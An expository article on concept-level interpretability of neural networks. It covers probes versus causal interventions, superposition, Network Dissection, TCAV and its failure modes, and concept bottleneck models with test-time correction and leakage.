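# Concept-Level Interpretability of Neural Networks, Compositional Reasoning and Safety Control

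## What a concept inside a neural network is

Concept-level interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that explains what happens inside a neural network in terms of concepts a person can name, such as "stripes", "San Francisco" or "hate speech". The designers of most networks choose an architecture and a training procedure but don't specify these concepts. The network forms its own internal distinctions as it learns a task such as sorting photographs or predicting the next word of a text.

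Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, describes the usual account of a network that classifies animals. The early layers respond to colours and textures, the middle layers to fur, eyes and ears, and the last layers to cats, dogs and cows. The training labels name only the animals, so any concepts of fur or ears inside the network emerged because they help to tell the animals apart. Räz thinks this account needs checking, which is harder than it looks, partly because "the network has the concept of fur" can mean several things.

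### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and passes on a new list. Most layers also apply a nonlinear function to the sums before passing them on. The simplest is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The list that a layer produces for a given input is its activation. In a simple layer, each entry in the list is the output of one neuron. This list is also a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries.

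The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one activation vector for each. Every layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that the vector after layer ℓ is a running sum:

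h_ℓ = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the token's initial vector, and a_k and m_k are the updates from the attention module and the MLP of layer k. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) Researchers call this sum the residual stream and speak of layers reading from it and writing to it, a description that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *Talking Heads*, an analysis of two language models, describes a case in which some layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them out. Because the stream is a sum, an investigator can remove a single contribution and let the rest of the computation continue.

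### Decodable, used, rightly named

The statement "this network represents the number of objects in the picture" may mean that the number is decodable, meaning that it can be worked out from the activations alone. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict whether a concept is present. A good probe score is evidence only that the activations contain the information. The input determines every activation in a deterministic network, so a good deal about the input may stay recoverable in later layers whether or not anything there depends on it.

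The statement may also mean that the network uses the number, so that its output would differ if the activations carried a different one. A probe alone cannot settle that; someone has to intervene. Ablation removes a unit or direction from the activations. If w is the direction that a probe has found for a concept, the experimenter subtracts from the activation h its component along w,

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

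and then lets the remaining layers run and compares the new output with the old. Activation replacement, or activation patching, swaps where ablation deletes. The experimenter runs the network on a picture of three objects and stores an activation, then runs it on a picture of five and overwrites the matching activation with the stored one. If the answer moves from five towards three, the replaced activation carried something on which the answer depends.

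Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that ablation can mislead whether or not it changes the output. The output may stay the same only because a second pathway carries the same information, or it may change because an imprecise removal also damaged neighbouring concepts.

The information a probe can decode from a network can differ from the information the network uses. *Before the Choice* (2026) traces this distinction to two works of 2021: Ravichander and colleagues showed that probes can score highly on properties a model does not need for its task, and Elazar and colleagues removed decodable information to see whether behaviour changed. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines the distinction in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the tokens that cover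 the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. A probe's score at a location is therefore not proof of whether the model uses that location.

Two results fit this pattern. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe with perfect accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text. The effect of intervening was concentrated at one early layer, so the probe's accuracy could not show which layer mattered. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits activations into learned features and ranks them twice, by their weight in a probe and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer is to them. Many features that the probe relied on had little influence on the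 answer. Measuring sensitivity to a small change is a weaker test than removing a feature, but the result fits the same pattern.

A concept that can be decoded from a network, and that the network uses, may still be given the wrong name. Researchers reported a unit for "airplane" in a network trained to recognise scenes, which had emerged because aeroplanes help to identify airfields and hangars. Räz objects that the same image patch fits more than one description, so the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees a plane. Philosophers know this problem from Quine as the indeterminacy of reference. Ablation does not resolve it, since removing the unit would hurt the recognition of hangars under either description. Examples that fit only one description would help, such as shiny tubes that are not planes, and Räz recommends synthetic datasets together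 with a combination of methods. Some concepts may have no fitting name. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about a feature on six levels. The lowest level requires that some decoder perform better with the activations than without them. A level near the top requires that an intervention change behaviour through the claimed pathway, and the highest requires that the account predict outcomes it was not fitted to. The paper states that a positive result on one level does not automatically carry over to another.

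### Concepts as directions

Most methods for finding concepts rest on the linear representation hypothesis, that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. If φ is that direction, the product φ·h measures how strongly the concept is present in activation h, and adding a multiple of φ to h should push the model's behaviour towards the concept. The weak version of the hypothesis is that some concepts are represented this way. The strong version is that all concepts are, and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + ….

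Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that there is a reason to expect networks to represent concepts as directions. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a direction in one step, whereas a concept in a more tangled form would take several layers to extract. They also cite an older observation about word vectors, that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The strong version of this hypothesis, that every concept is a single direction, conflicts with representations that no single direction describes well, such as features spread over several interacting subspaces. Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings. That seems right, so a failed search for a direction does not rule out that the network represents the concept in another form.

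### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

If concepts are directions, they need not line up with single neurons, and often they do not. A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things; Räz mentions one that responds to both cats and cars. This can be harmless. Suppose two features each lie along a different neuron's axis, and we rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back makes each neuron respond to only one feature again.

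The less harmless possibility is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can store three features, such as "stripes", "fur" and "wheels", as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is then −0.5, so a readout along one direction also picks up the other features. The table shows the readings when the active features have strength 1.

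| Active features | Readings (stripes, fur, wheels) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Stripes and fur | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the ReLU removes the interference and the result is exact. With two, each reading is only half the true value. With all three, the arrows cancel, and Shi and colleagues note that no decoder can distinguish this case from an empty input. When the strengths are unequal, the weaker feature's reading is even less accurate. If stripes have strength 1 and fur has strength 0.4, the reading for fur is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which the ReLU sets to 0.

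The scheme relies on few features being active at once. If each of the three features appears independently in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs with at least one feature have two or more. If each appears in half of inputs, that share is 57%.

Networks can learn such arrangements through training. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. Larger layers have far more room, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *From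 Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions that overlap less with others.

These results are well established for toy networks, but Elhage and colleagues found it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but these can also arise when a layer has enough neurons for all its features. Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about whether superposition explains polysemantic neurons in large models.

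### Concepts and heat maps

A more familiar kind of explanation is the heat map, or saliency map, which colours the pixels of a picture or the words of a sentence by their influence on the output. One common method estimates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a photograph that a network classifies as a hangar, the map might highlight a patch in the middle, leaving the viewer to guess whether the network responded to the aeroplane, its shadow or the concrete behind it. A concept explanation of the same decision might be that the activations contain "aeroplane" and that removing it makes "hangar" less likely. Researchers can test that claim on other photographs.

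Barez and colleagues add that a heat map shows which regions matter but not how the network represents them, and that different methods can produce quite different maps for the same prediction. Concept explanations give more information because they use a word where a heat map only highlights a region, but the word can be wrong.

### From concepts to rules

Composition means building a complex concept or conclusion from simpler ones in a way that depends on how the parts are combined. It can happen inside the network, as when a vision model builds a car detector from detectors for windows, wheels and car body. It can also happen outside the network. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes a system in which probes detect "long train" and "freight train" in the activations, and a written rule is then used to conclude that the picture shows a long freight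 train. A list of concepts is not enough in general, because "a red cube and a blue ball" contains the same concepts as "a blue cube and a red ball". Keeping track of which property belongs to which object, known as the binding problem, requires an additional mechanism.

Researchers who study reasoning want units that are either present or absent. A proposition such as "the train is long" is either true or false, so they can chain rules together, prove that a conclusion follows, or find the faulty premise. In a neural network, a concept is present to some degree, so someone has to choose a cut-off above which it counts as present.

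The three directions in the plane show how this can fail. Suppose a rule should fire when stripes and fur are both present, and a feature counts as present if its reading is above 0.6. This cut-off works when full-strength features appear one at a time. When both appear, each reads 0.5, so the rule doesn't fire. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 fixes this, but then a lone feature at half strength also counts as present. Two dimensions exaggerate the problem, since directions in a large layer can overlap much less. Still, a conjunction needs several features at once, and superposition works best when features appear separately.

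Work on concepts has three strands: finding them in a network or building them in, composing them, and using them to control models. The strands are connected because people state rules and safeguards in terms of concepts. A moderation policy might forbid hate speech unless a text quotes it in order to condemn it, and nobody could write that policy in terms of pixels or neuron numbers. To enforce it inside a model, someone has to find "hate speech" and "quotation" in the activations, join them with an "unless", and act on the result. Lee and colleagues call concepts a natural link between learning and reasoning, because a reasoning system can draw conclusions from the concepts a network supplies and can also change those concepts to correct the network. Detecting a violation requires only that the concept can be decoded from the activations, but correcting the model requires a concept that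 the model uses. In both cases, the system enforces the policy as its writers intended only if the concept found in the model matches the word they used for it.

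## Testing a network for a concept chosen in advance

To find out whether a network has a concept that matches a given word, such as "stripes", an investigator can collect images that show stripes and compare the network's activations on them with its activations on other images. The oldest methods of this kind look for the concept in a single unit, and later ones look for a direction in the activations of a whole layer.

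### Scoring single units against labelled images

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) examined the units of convolutional networks, a common type of network for images. Each unit applies the same small filter at every position of the image, producing a grid of numbers, called an activation map, that shows where the unit responded. To compare these maps with known concepts, the researchers merged several datasets into one, Broden, which has labels for about 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that belong to the concept.

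The method treats each unit as if its job were to outline a concept. The researchers first find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. They enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and keep the region M above the threshold. Then they compare M with the labelled region L of each concept by intersection over union, summed over the images:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

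If M covers 1,000 pixels, L covers 3,000 and 400 pixels lie in both, the union is 3,600 pixels and the score is 0.11. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its best score is above 0.04, and name it after the concept with that score. This cut-off is low, since M and L need to share only about 8% of their area if they are the same size. A higher cut-off would be hard to meet for common concepts such as sky, because a region limited to the top 0.5% of positions cannot cover all of the sky even if every pixel in the region is sky. Other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

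The researchers also asked crowd workers whether the method's names for units in a scene-recognition network fitted the image patches that activated those units most. Among units that people could interpret, the workers accepted 71% of the method's names in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82% of the names that people had written. Some disagreements were of the kind that worries Räz. For example, the method named one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". The method also cannot name a unit after a concept that is missing from Broden.

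Finding units that match concepts would mean little if random directions in activation space matched concepts just as often. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer. The rotation destroyed no information, since a later layer could undo it, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Single units in this network therefore matched far more concepts than random directions did. The test did not compare single units with directions fitted to a concept.

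Fitted directions matter because a concept may be spread over several units. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, describe an early method of this kind, Net2Vec, which learns a weight for each unit so that the units together recognise the concept. The list of weights is a vector for the concept. (Other researchers keep the single unit and describe it with a logical formula over several concepts.)

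### Concept activation vectors and TCAV

A high overlap score is evidence that a unit carries information about a concept, but the network's answer may not depend on that unit. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed "testing with concept activation vectors" (TCAV) to measure how much a network's answer depends on a concept. For example, TCAV can measure how much stripes matter when a network classifies an image as a zebra. The procedure has six steps.

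1. The analyst collects images that show the concept and a set of random images. The concept need not be among the network's training labels, and 30 images from a search engine were enough in one of the tests.
2. She runs both sets through the network and stores the activations at one layer.
3. She trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the vector v at right angles to that surface, pointing to the concept's side and scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector (CAV).
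4. For each image of the class, she computes the directional derivative S = ∇g(h)·v. Here h is the image's activation and g is the function that the remaining layers compute from h to the class score. The gradient ∇g(h) lists how fast the class score rises with each entry of h, so S is how fast it rises when h moves along v.
5. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive.
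6. She repeats steps 3 to 5 with new random images, typically 500 times, and runs a t-test on whether the mean score differs from 0.5.

For a layer with only two neurons, the classifier might give v = (0.6, 0.8) for stripes. If the gradient for one zebra photograph is (2, −1), then S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. If 83 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive S, the TCAV score is 0.83. The score uses only the sign of S, so a photograph with S = 40 would count the same as this one.

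The last step is necessary because any two sets of images, even random ones, give a vector. In one layer, this step removed a spurious high score for "dotted" in the zebra class. But a score can be significant without being large. If 500 scores have a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean is more than four standard errors from 0.5 and easily passes the test. The test also assumes that a meaningless vector would score 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the mean score of CAVs trained on random images, computed for each layer.

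Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could check independently. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and in some of the training sets replaced a share of the captions with random words. A network trained on such pictures can rely on the picture, the caption or both, so the researchers removed the captions and measured the network's accuracy without them. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture was high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. Fifty crowd workers who saw heat maps for two of the networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

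In a medical test, the network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. The TCAV score for grade 1 was fairly high for a type of lesion that doctors associate with a higher grade. The network often gave grade 2 to grade 1 cases, and the score suggested a plausible cause of this error.

These tests are small, but they support the claim that TCAV measures more than whether a concept can be decoded, since the gradient depends on everything the network computes after the chosen layer. A TCAV score is still weaker evidence than ablation, because the derivative describes only the effect of a very small step along v. The score measures sensitivity to stripes only if v represents stripes.

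### Three ways to get a direction

The normal of a classifier is the direction that best separates the examples, which may differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose the concept adds 1 to the first of two neurons, while an unrelated disturbance n adds the same amount to both. The activation is (1 + n, n) with the concept and (n, n) without it. The classifier's best direction is (1, −1), because subtracting the second neuron cancels the disturbance. If a class's score depends only on the second neuron and falls as that neuron rises, the derivative of the score along the classifier's direction is positive. The concept then appears to raise the score, although it has no effect on it.

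A simpler method is to subtract the average activation of the images without the concept from the average of those with it:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

In the example, this difference of means is (1, 0), exactly what the concept adds, and the derivative for that class is zero. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, cite earlier evidence that the difference of means is more robust to noise than a classifier. In their own tests, it worked well with few examples but stopped improving as they added more. Averaging also keeps whatever usually accompanies the concept. If 99 of 100 photographs of cars also show a road, the road becomes part of the direction and the one exception hardly changes it, whereas a classifier can learn from exceptions. In practice, the two methods gave surprisingly similar directions.

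A concept direction can also come from text. Vision-language models such as CLIP learn to place a picture and its caption close together in one space, so the vector for the word "striped" can serve as a concept direction without any example images. To test a different network, the analyst has to map between the two activation spaces. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite work by Moayeri and colleagues in which a linear map was often enough. A text-derived direction depends on how captions use the word and, when testing a different network, on the quality of the map. *Probing the Probes* does not include text-derived directions in its evaluation, so its results don't show how they compare with the other two.

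### Layers, correlated concepts and image position

Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a dataset of artificial images of shapes in various colours and textures, to study what can go wrong with CAVs. They chose which properties define each class and which occur together, so they knew which concepts an accurate network had to use.

The paper first compares CAVs from different layers. Two CAVs for stripes are consistent if adding the first to an earlier layer always has the same effect as adding the second to a later one. Nonlinear layers generally prevent this. With a ReLU in between, adding 1 to an entry of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an entry of −2 leaves the output at 0. The paper proves that the CAVs can be consistent only if the computation between the layers is linear, except for a component that repeats exactly with each step along the CAV, which is unlikely in a trained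 network.

TCAV scores from different layers can therefore contradict each other. Probes for shapes had over 93% accuracy in every layer of a network trained on Elements, but the scores for "cross" indicated a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, stripes appeared to matter for tigers and leopards in a late layer but not in earlier ones. The researchers rated the agreement between layers from 0 (evenly split) to 1 (all on the same side of the random baseline). The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. Agreement was 0.5 or less in 23% of cases for Elements and 14% for ImageNet, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. A conclusion drawn from a single layer therefore deserves little trust. The researchers recommend testing several layers, which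 exposes contradictions but does not resolve them.

Correlated concepts are a more serious problem because they can make a score wrong without any visible contradiction. In one version of Elements, only triangles could be red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" then pointed in partly the same direction, and "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles". The network had classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so it was probably not relying on red. The problem is worse because TCAV counts only the signs of the derivatives. If the gradient pointed exactly along "triangle" for every image, and the CAV for "red" had a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with that direction (0 means at right angles, 1 the same direction), every derivative for "red" would be slightly positive and its TCAV score would be 1.

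Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing the cosine similarities between CAVs and checking them against what one knows about the concepts. In Elements, concepts that exclude each other often had negative similarities, so the vector for "red" also carried "not blue" and "not green". A more demanding remedy is to change the concept in the input. Gupta and Narayanan describe the causal concept effect, proposed by Goyal and colleagues, which is the difference in average output between inputs with the concept switched on and inputs with it switched off:

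CaCE = E[f(x) | do(c = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(c = 0)]

The "do" means that the analyst sets the concept c and leaves everything else unchanged. If vertical bars are always red and horizontal bars are always green, this requires images of green vertical bars. Such images are easy to make artificially, but for photographs the analyst needs a generator that can change one concept without changing others.

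A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the example images. A convolutional layer produces a separate set of numbers for each image position, and the usual classifier gives each number its own weight. If all the example stripes are on the left, the CAV represents "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues detect this by arranging the CAV's entries by position and plotting the length of the vector at each one. They also deliberately trained CAVs for specific positions. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", CAVs from examples with the concept on the left had high scores, while those from examples with it on the right often did not differ from the random baseline. If position should not matter, the analyst can flip the example images at random or sum the activations over all positions before training the classifier.

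### What a probe's accuracy leaves open

Investigators usually judge a CAV by how accurately its classifier recognises the concept in new images. But the classifier may have learned the task itself instead of relying on what the network already represents. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed the control task to check for this problem in probes on language models. To check a probe for parts of speech, the experimenter gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so that "cat" might always be 7 and "run" always 3, and then trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The language model could not have learned the random labels in training, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word has which label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with 95% accuracy on parts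 of speech has a selectivity of 35 points if it scores 60% on random labels, but only 5 points if it scores 90%. In the second case, the 95% is weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech. Experimenters can address low selectivity by using a simpler probe or fewer training examples.

The random label has to belong to something that recurs, such as a word, because no probe could do better than chance on new photographs if each photograph had its own random label. Image probes can still memorise their training data easily. For each of 148 concepts, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained linear probes on 50 images with the concept and 50 without, in a layer with far more than 100 dimensions. The probes separated the training images perfectly for every concept.

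Control tasks do not detect a probe that has learned the wrong thing from the network. A probe for "car" that responds to roads uses information that is in the activations, so it can have high selectivity. *Probing the Probes* examines this failure for 148 object concepts, such as cars and buildings. For each concept, the researchers trained an ordinary probe on ResNet-50 and collected images that it wrongly classified as containing the object. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary images without the object. The second probe had never seen an example of the concept, but it recognised it with 74% accuracy on average, against 81% for the first probe. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the directions of "sink" and "toilet".

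This result calls for some caution because the first probe selected the training images for the second, so the two would resemble each other to some extent even if the first had learned the right concept. The researchers ran a more direct test by cutting the objects out of the test images and pasting them onto random backgrounds. The table shows accuracy for three kinds of direction, where 50% is chance. "Outline" directions come from a probe trained to mark the pixels of the object, and "pooled" means the researchers summed the activations over all positions.

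| Direction | Original images | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier normal | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Outline | 63.3% | 59.0% |
| Classifier normal, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% |
| Difference of means, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% |
| Outline, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% |

On the pasted images, the two standard methods lose most of their advantage over chance. Part of the drop may occur because these images look unlike anything in the network's training data. But the outline directions lose much less on the same images, so most of the drop more likely comes from reliance on the background. In a map of where the evidence came from, only 16% of the ordinary classifier's positive contributions lay on the object, which supports this explanation. Some probes for "building" relied on an upper corner of the image, perhaps to detect sky.

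The directions still carried some information about their concepts. When the researchers moved activations along the direction for "dog", the scores of dog breeds rose about 70% of the time, while those of most other classes rose about half the time. A direction can therefore contain the intended concept along with much else, and a TCAV score computed from it cannot separate the two. The researchers recommend reporting accuracy on random backgrounds alongside ordinary accuracy, and inspecting synthetic images optimised to match the direction. Training on outlines helped, as did pooling, but outlines require pixel labels and suit only concepts with a definite place in the image, which excludes most of the concepts a language model's safety monitor would have to detect.

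### Choosing the negative examples

The direction also depends on which images without the concept are used, as Nicolson and colleagues found with a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. They wanted CAVs for signs that dermatologists use, such as irregular streaks. With random skin images as negatives, the classifiers' accuracy was 50–65%. When they used images in which an expert had labelled the sign as absent, accuracy rose to 60–75%.

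The better classifiers did not give better concepts. "Regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures" should point in different directions, but the directions for each sign's regular and irregular versions were now often more similar to each other than to any others. The researchers suspect this is because both versions used the same negative images. A classifier can separate either kind of blood vessel from skin without visible vessels by detecting vessels of any kind. To separate regular from irregular, the analyst can train a classifier on one set directly against the other, which gives what Kim and colleagues call a relative CAV.

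Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful TCAV scores, although the scores did not reveal the problem. Many agreed across layers, and those for irregular signs were high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect.

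## Models built to decide through named concepts

Probes and CAVs look for a concept in a trained network, and the direction they find may encode much else besides. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) avoids this search. Its designers choose a list of concepts in advance, train the first part of the model to predict them from the input, and have the second part compute the answer from those predictions alone. A radiologist could see that the model rated a knee as severely arthritic partly because it detected a bone spur, and could mark the spur as absent if it was only an artefact of the X-ray.

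Researchers built models of this kind for faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed that the gap in accuracy could be small. They took a standard image network, resized one layer to have one neuron per concept, and trained each neuron to match its concept.

### Training the two parts

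The first part of the model, g, predicts concept scores ĉ = g(x) from an input x. The second part, f, predicts the answer ŷ = f(ĉ) from those scores. Each training example includes the correct concepts c and the correct answer y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train g and f.

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to predict the answer from the correct concepts. Only at test time does f receive g's imperfect predictions.
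- In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's errors.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising a combined loss:

L = Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

Here i indexes the training examples and j indexes the concepts. L_Y measures the error in the answer, L_C measures the error in a concept, and λ sets the weight given to the concept errors. With λ close to 0, the result is an ordinary network whose middle layer has no fixed meaning. A very large λ comes close to sequential training.

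The first test used 36,369 knee X-rays. The models graded osteoarthritis from 0 to 3 based on ten signs that radiologists use for this grade, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second test used 11,788 photographs of birds, which the models sorted into 200 species based on 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The table shows the root mean square error for the knee grades and the error rate for the bird species.

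| Training | Knees (error in grades) | Birds (wrong species) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, but it reduced accuracy on birds by between 2 and 7 percentage points. The knee task suits the method unusually well because doctors define the grade by the same signs that the model uses as concepts. The sequential model needed about a quarter of the knee data to match the ordinary network. The bottleneck models also recognised the concepts better than linear probes did on the ordinary network. On the bird attributes, their error rate was about 3%, compared with 9% for the probes.

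Koh and colleagues also tested whether the models relied on backgrounds, a weakness that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues later found in probes. They pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own kind of background in training, then reassigned the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species 63% of the time, and the bottleneck models 48–50%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so in training the attribute appeared against many backgrounds and was less tied to any one of them than a species was. The bottleneck models still made about twice as many errors as on the original photographs.

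### Correcting a concept at test time

Because f receives nothing but the concept scores, a user can overwrite a score and recompute the answer. Suppose a model decides between two sparrow species from two scores, c₁ for "striped chest" and c₂ for "warm-coloured chest", and computes

logit = 2c₁ − 3c₂ + 0.5

The probability of the first species is 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). With c = (0.9, 0.7), the logit is 1.8 − 2.1 + 0.5 = 0.2 and the probability is about 0.55. If an expert sees no warm colour on the chest and sets c₂ to 0, the logit rises to 2.3 and the probability to about 0.91.

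Such an edit shows how the model responds, which does not necessarily reflect cause and effect in the world. If swelling tends to accompany arthritis, correcting the value for swelling can improve the predicted grade even if swelling does not cause arthritis.

To measure how much corrections helped, Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who always knew the correct value of a concept. In the knee task, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 grades. In the bird task, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. They chose the groups at random, so many of the corrections probably concerned attributes that did not matter for identifying the bird.

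The gain from correcting concepts also depended on the training method. Without corrections, the independent model was slightly worse than the others on the knee data, but it was better when the simulated expert corrected all ten concepts, because its f had learned from correct values. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, replacing the concept scores with the correct values slightly increased the error, so the scores can't have meant quite what their names suggested.

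People make mistakes that the simulated expert did not. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested 705 people on two tasks, telling fraudulent emails from legitimate ones and telling two sparrow species apart. Each person judged ten items with one of four levels of support. The model labeled eight of the ten correctly.

| Support | Emails (accuracy) | Birds (accuracy) |
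|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could correct | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of support helped, with no significant difference between them. On birds, only the two versions with concepts were significantly better than no support, and neither was significantly better than the label alone. About a third of the people who could correct concepts never did. The rest were 86% accurate on birds, just significantly above the 79% for the label alone (p = 0.049), but they may simply have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because the same exclusion made no difference on emails. Still, a borderline result in a selected group is weak evidence for a benefit.

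People were more likely to change wrong concepts than correct ones. On birds, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. On emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" or "operational tone" are partly a matter of opinion, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the correct ones. Because people left two thirds of the wrong concepts unchanged even on birds, the large gains in Koh and colleagues' simulation are better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

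### Leakage

A correction works as intended only if f uses each score solely as a measure of the concept it is named after. A soft score can take any value between 0 and 1, so it can also carry other information, a problem researchers call leakage. Joint training might produce a score of 0.7 for a bone spur in a grade 2 knee and 0.9 for an identical spur in a grade 3 knee. A doctor would read both scores as "bone spur present", while f could use the difference to tell the grades apart. The spur would then appear to explain the higher grade, when the real reason was whatever else in the X-ray had raised the score.

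Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, exposed leakage by training knee models with a single concept in the bottleneck. One sign gives limited information about the grade. A predictor given the sign's correct value had an error between 0.59 and 0.80 grades, depending on the sign. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten signs, which was possible only if the single score carried information about the grade beyond the sign itself. The errors of the independent models stayed within 0.06 of those of the predictor given the correct value, and the errors of the sequential models within 0.09, so both leaked little, if at all.

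The same paper used heat maps to check which parts of the image the network used to predict the bird concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the one for "leg colour" did not highlight the legs, even with independent training. Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that the heat-map methods may be at fault. The labels are another likely cause. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes, so a bird photographed from behind could still be labelled as having a striped breast. A network can predict that label only by recognising the species from other features.

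The most direct repair is to round each score to 0 or 1 before f receives it. These hard concepts remove the difference between 0.7 and 0.9, but they also remove genuine doubt. In the sparrow example, rounding turns (0.9, 0.7) into (1, 1), and the probability drops from 0.55 to 0.38, which reverses the answer. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on bottleneck models, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) add that hard concepts are more difficult to train and may be too rigid for properties that come in degrees. Independent training is a milder remedy, but it requires concept labels for both parts, and its error rate on birds was 4 points higher than that of joint training.

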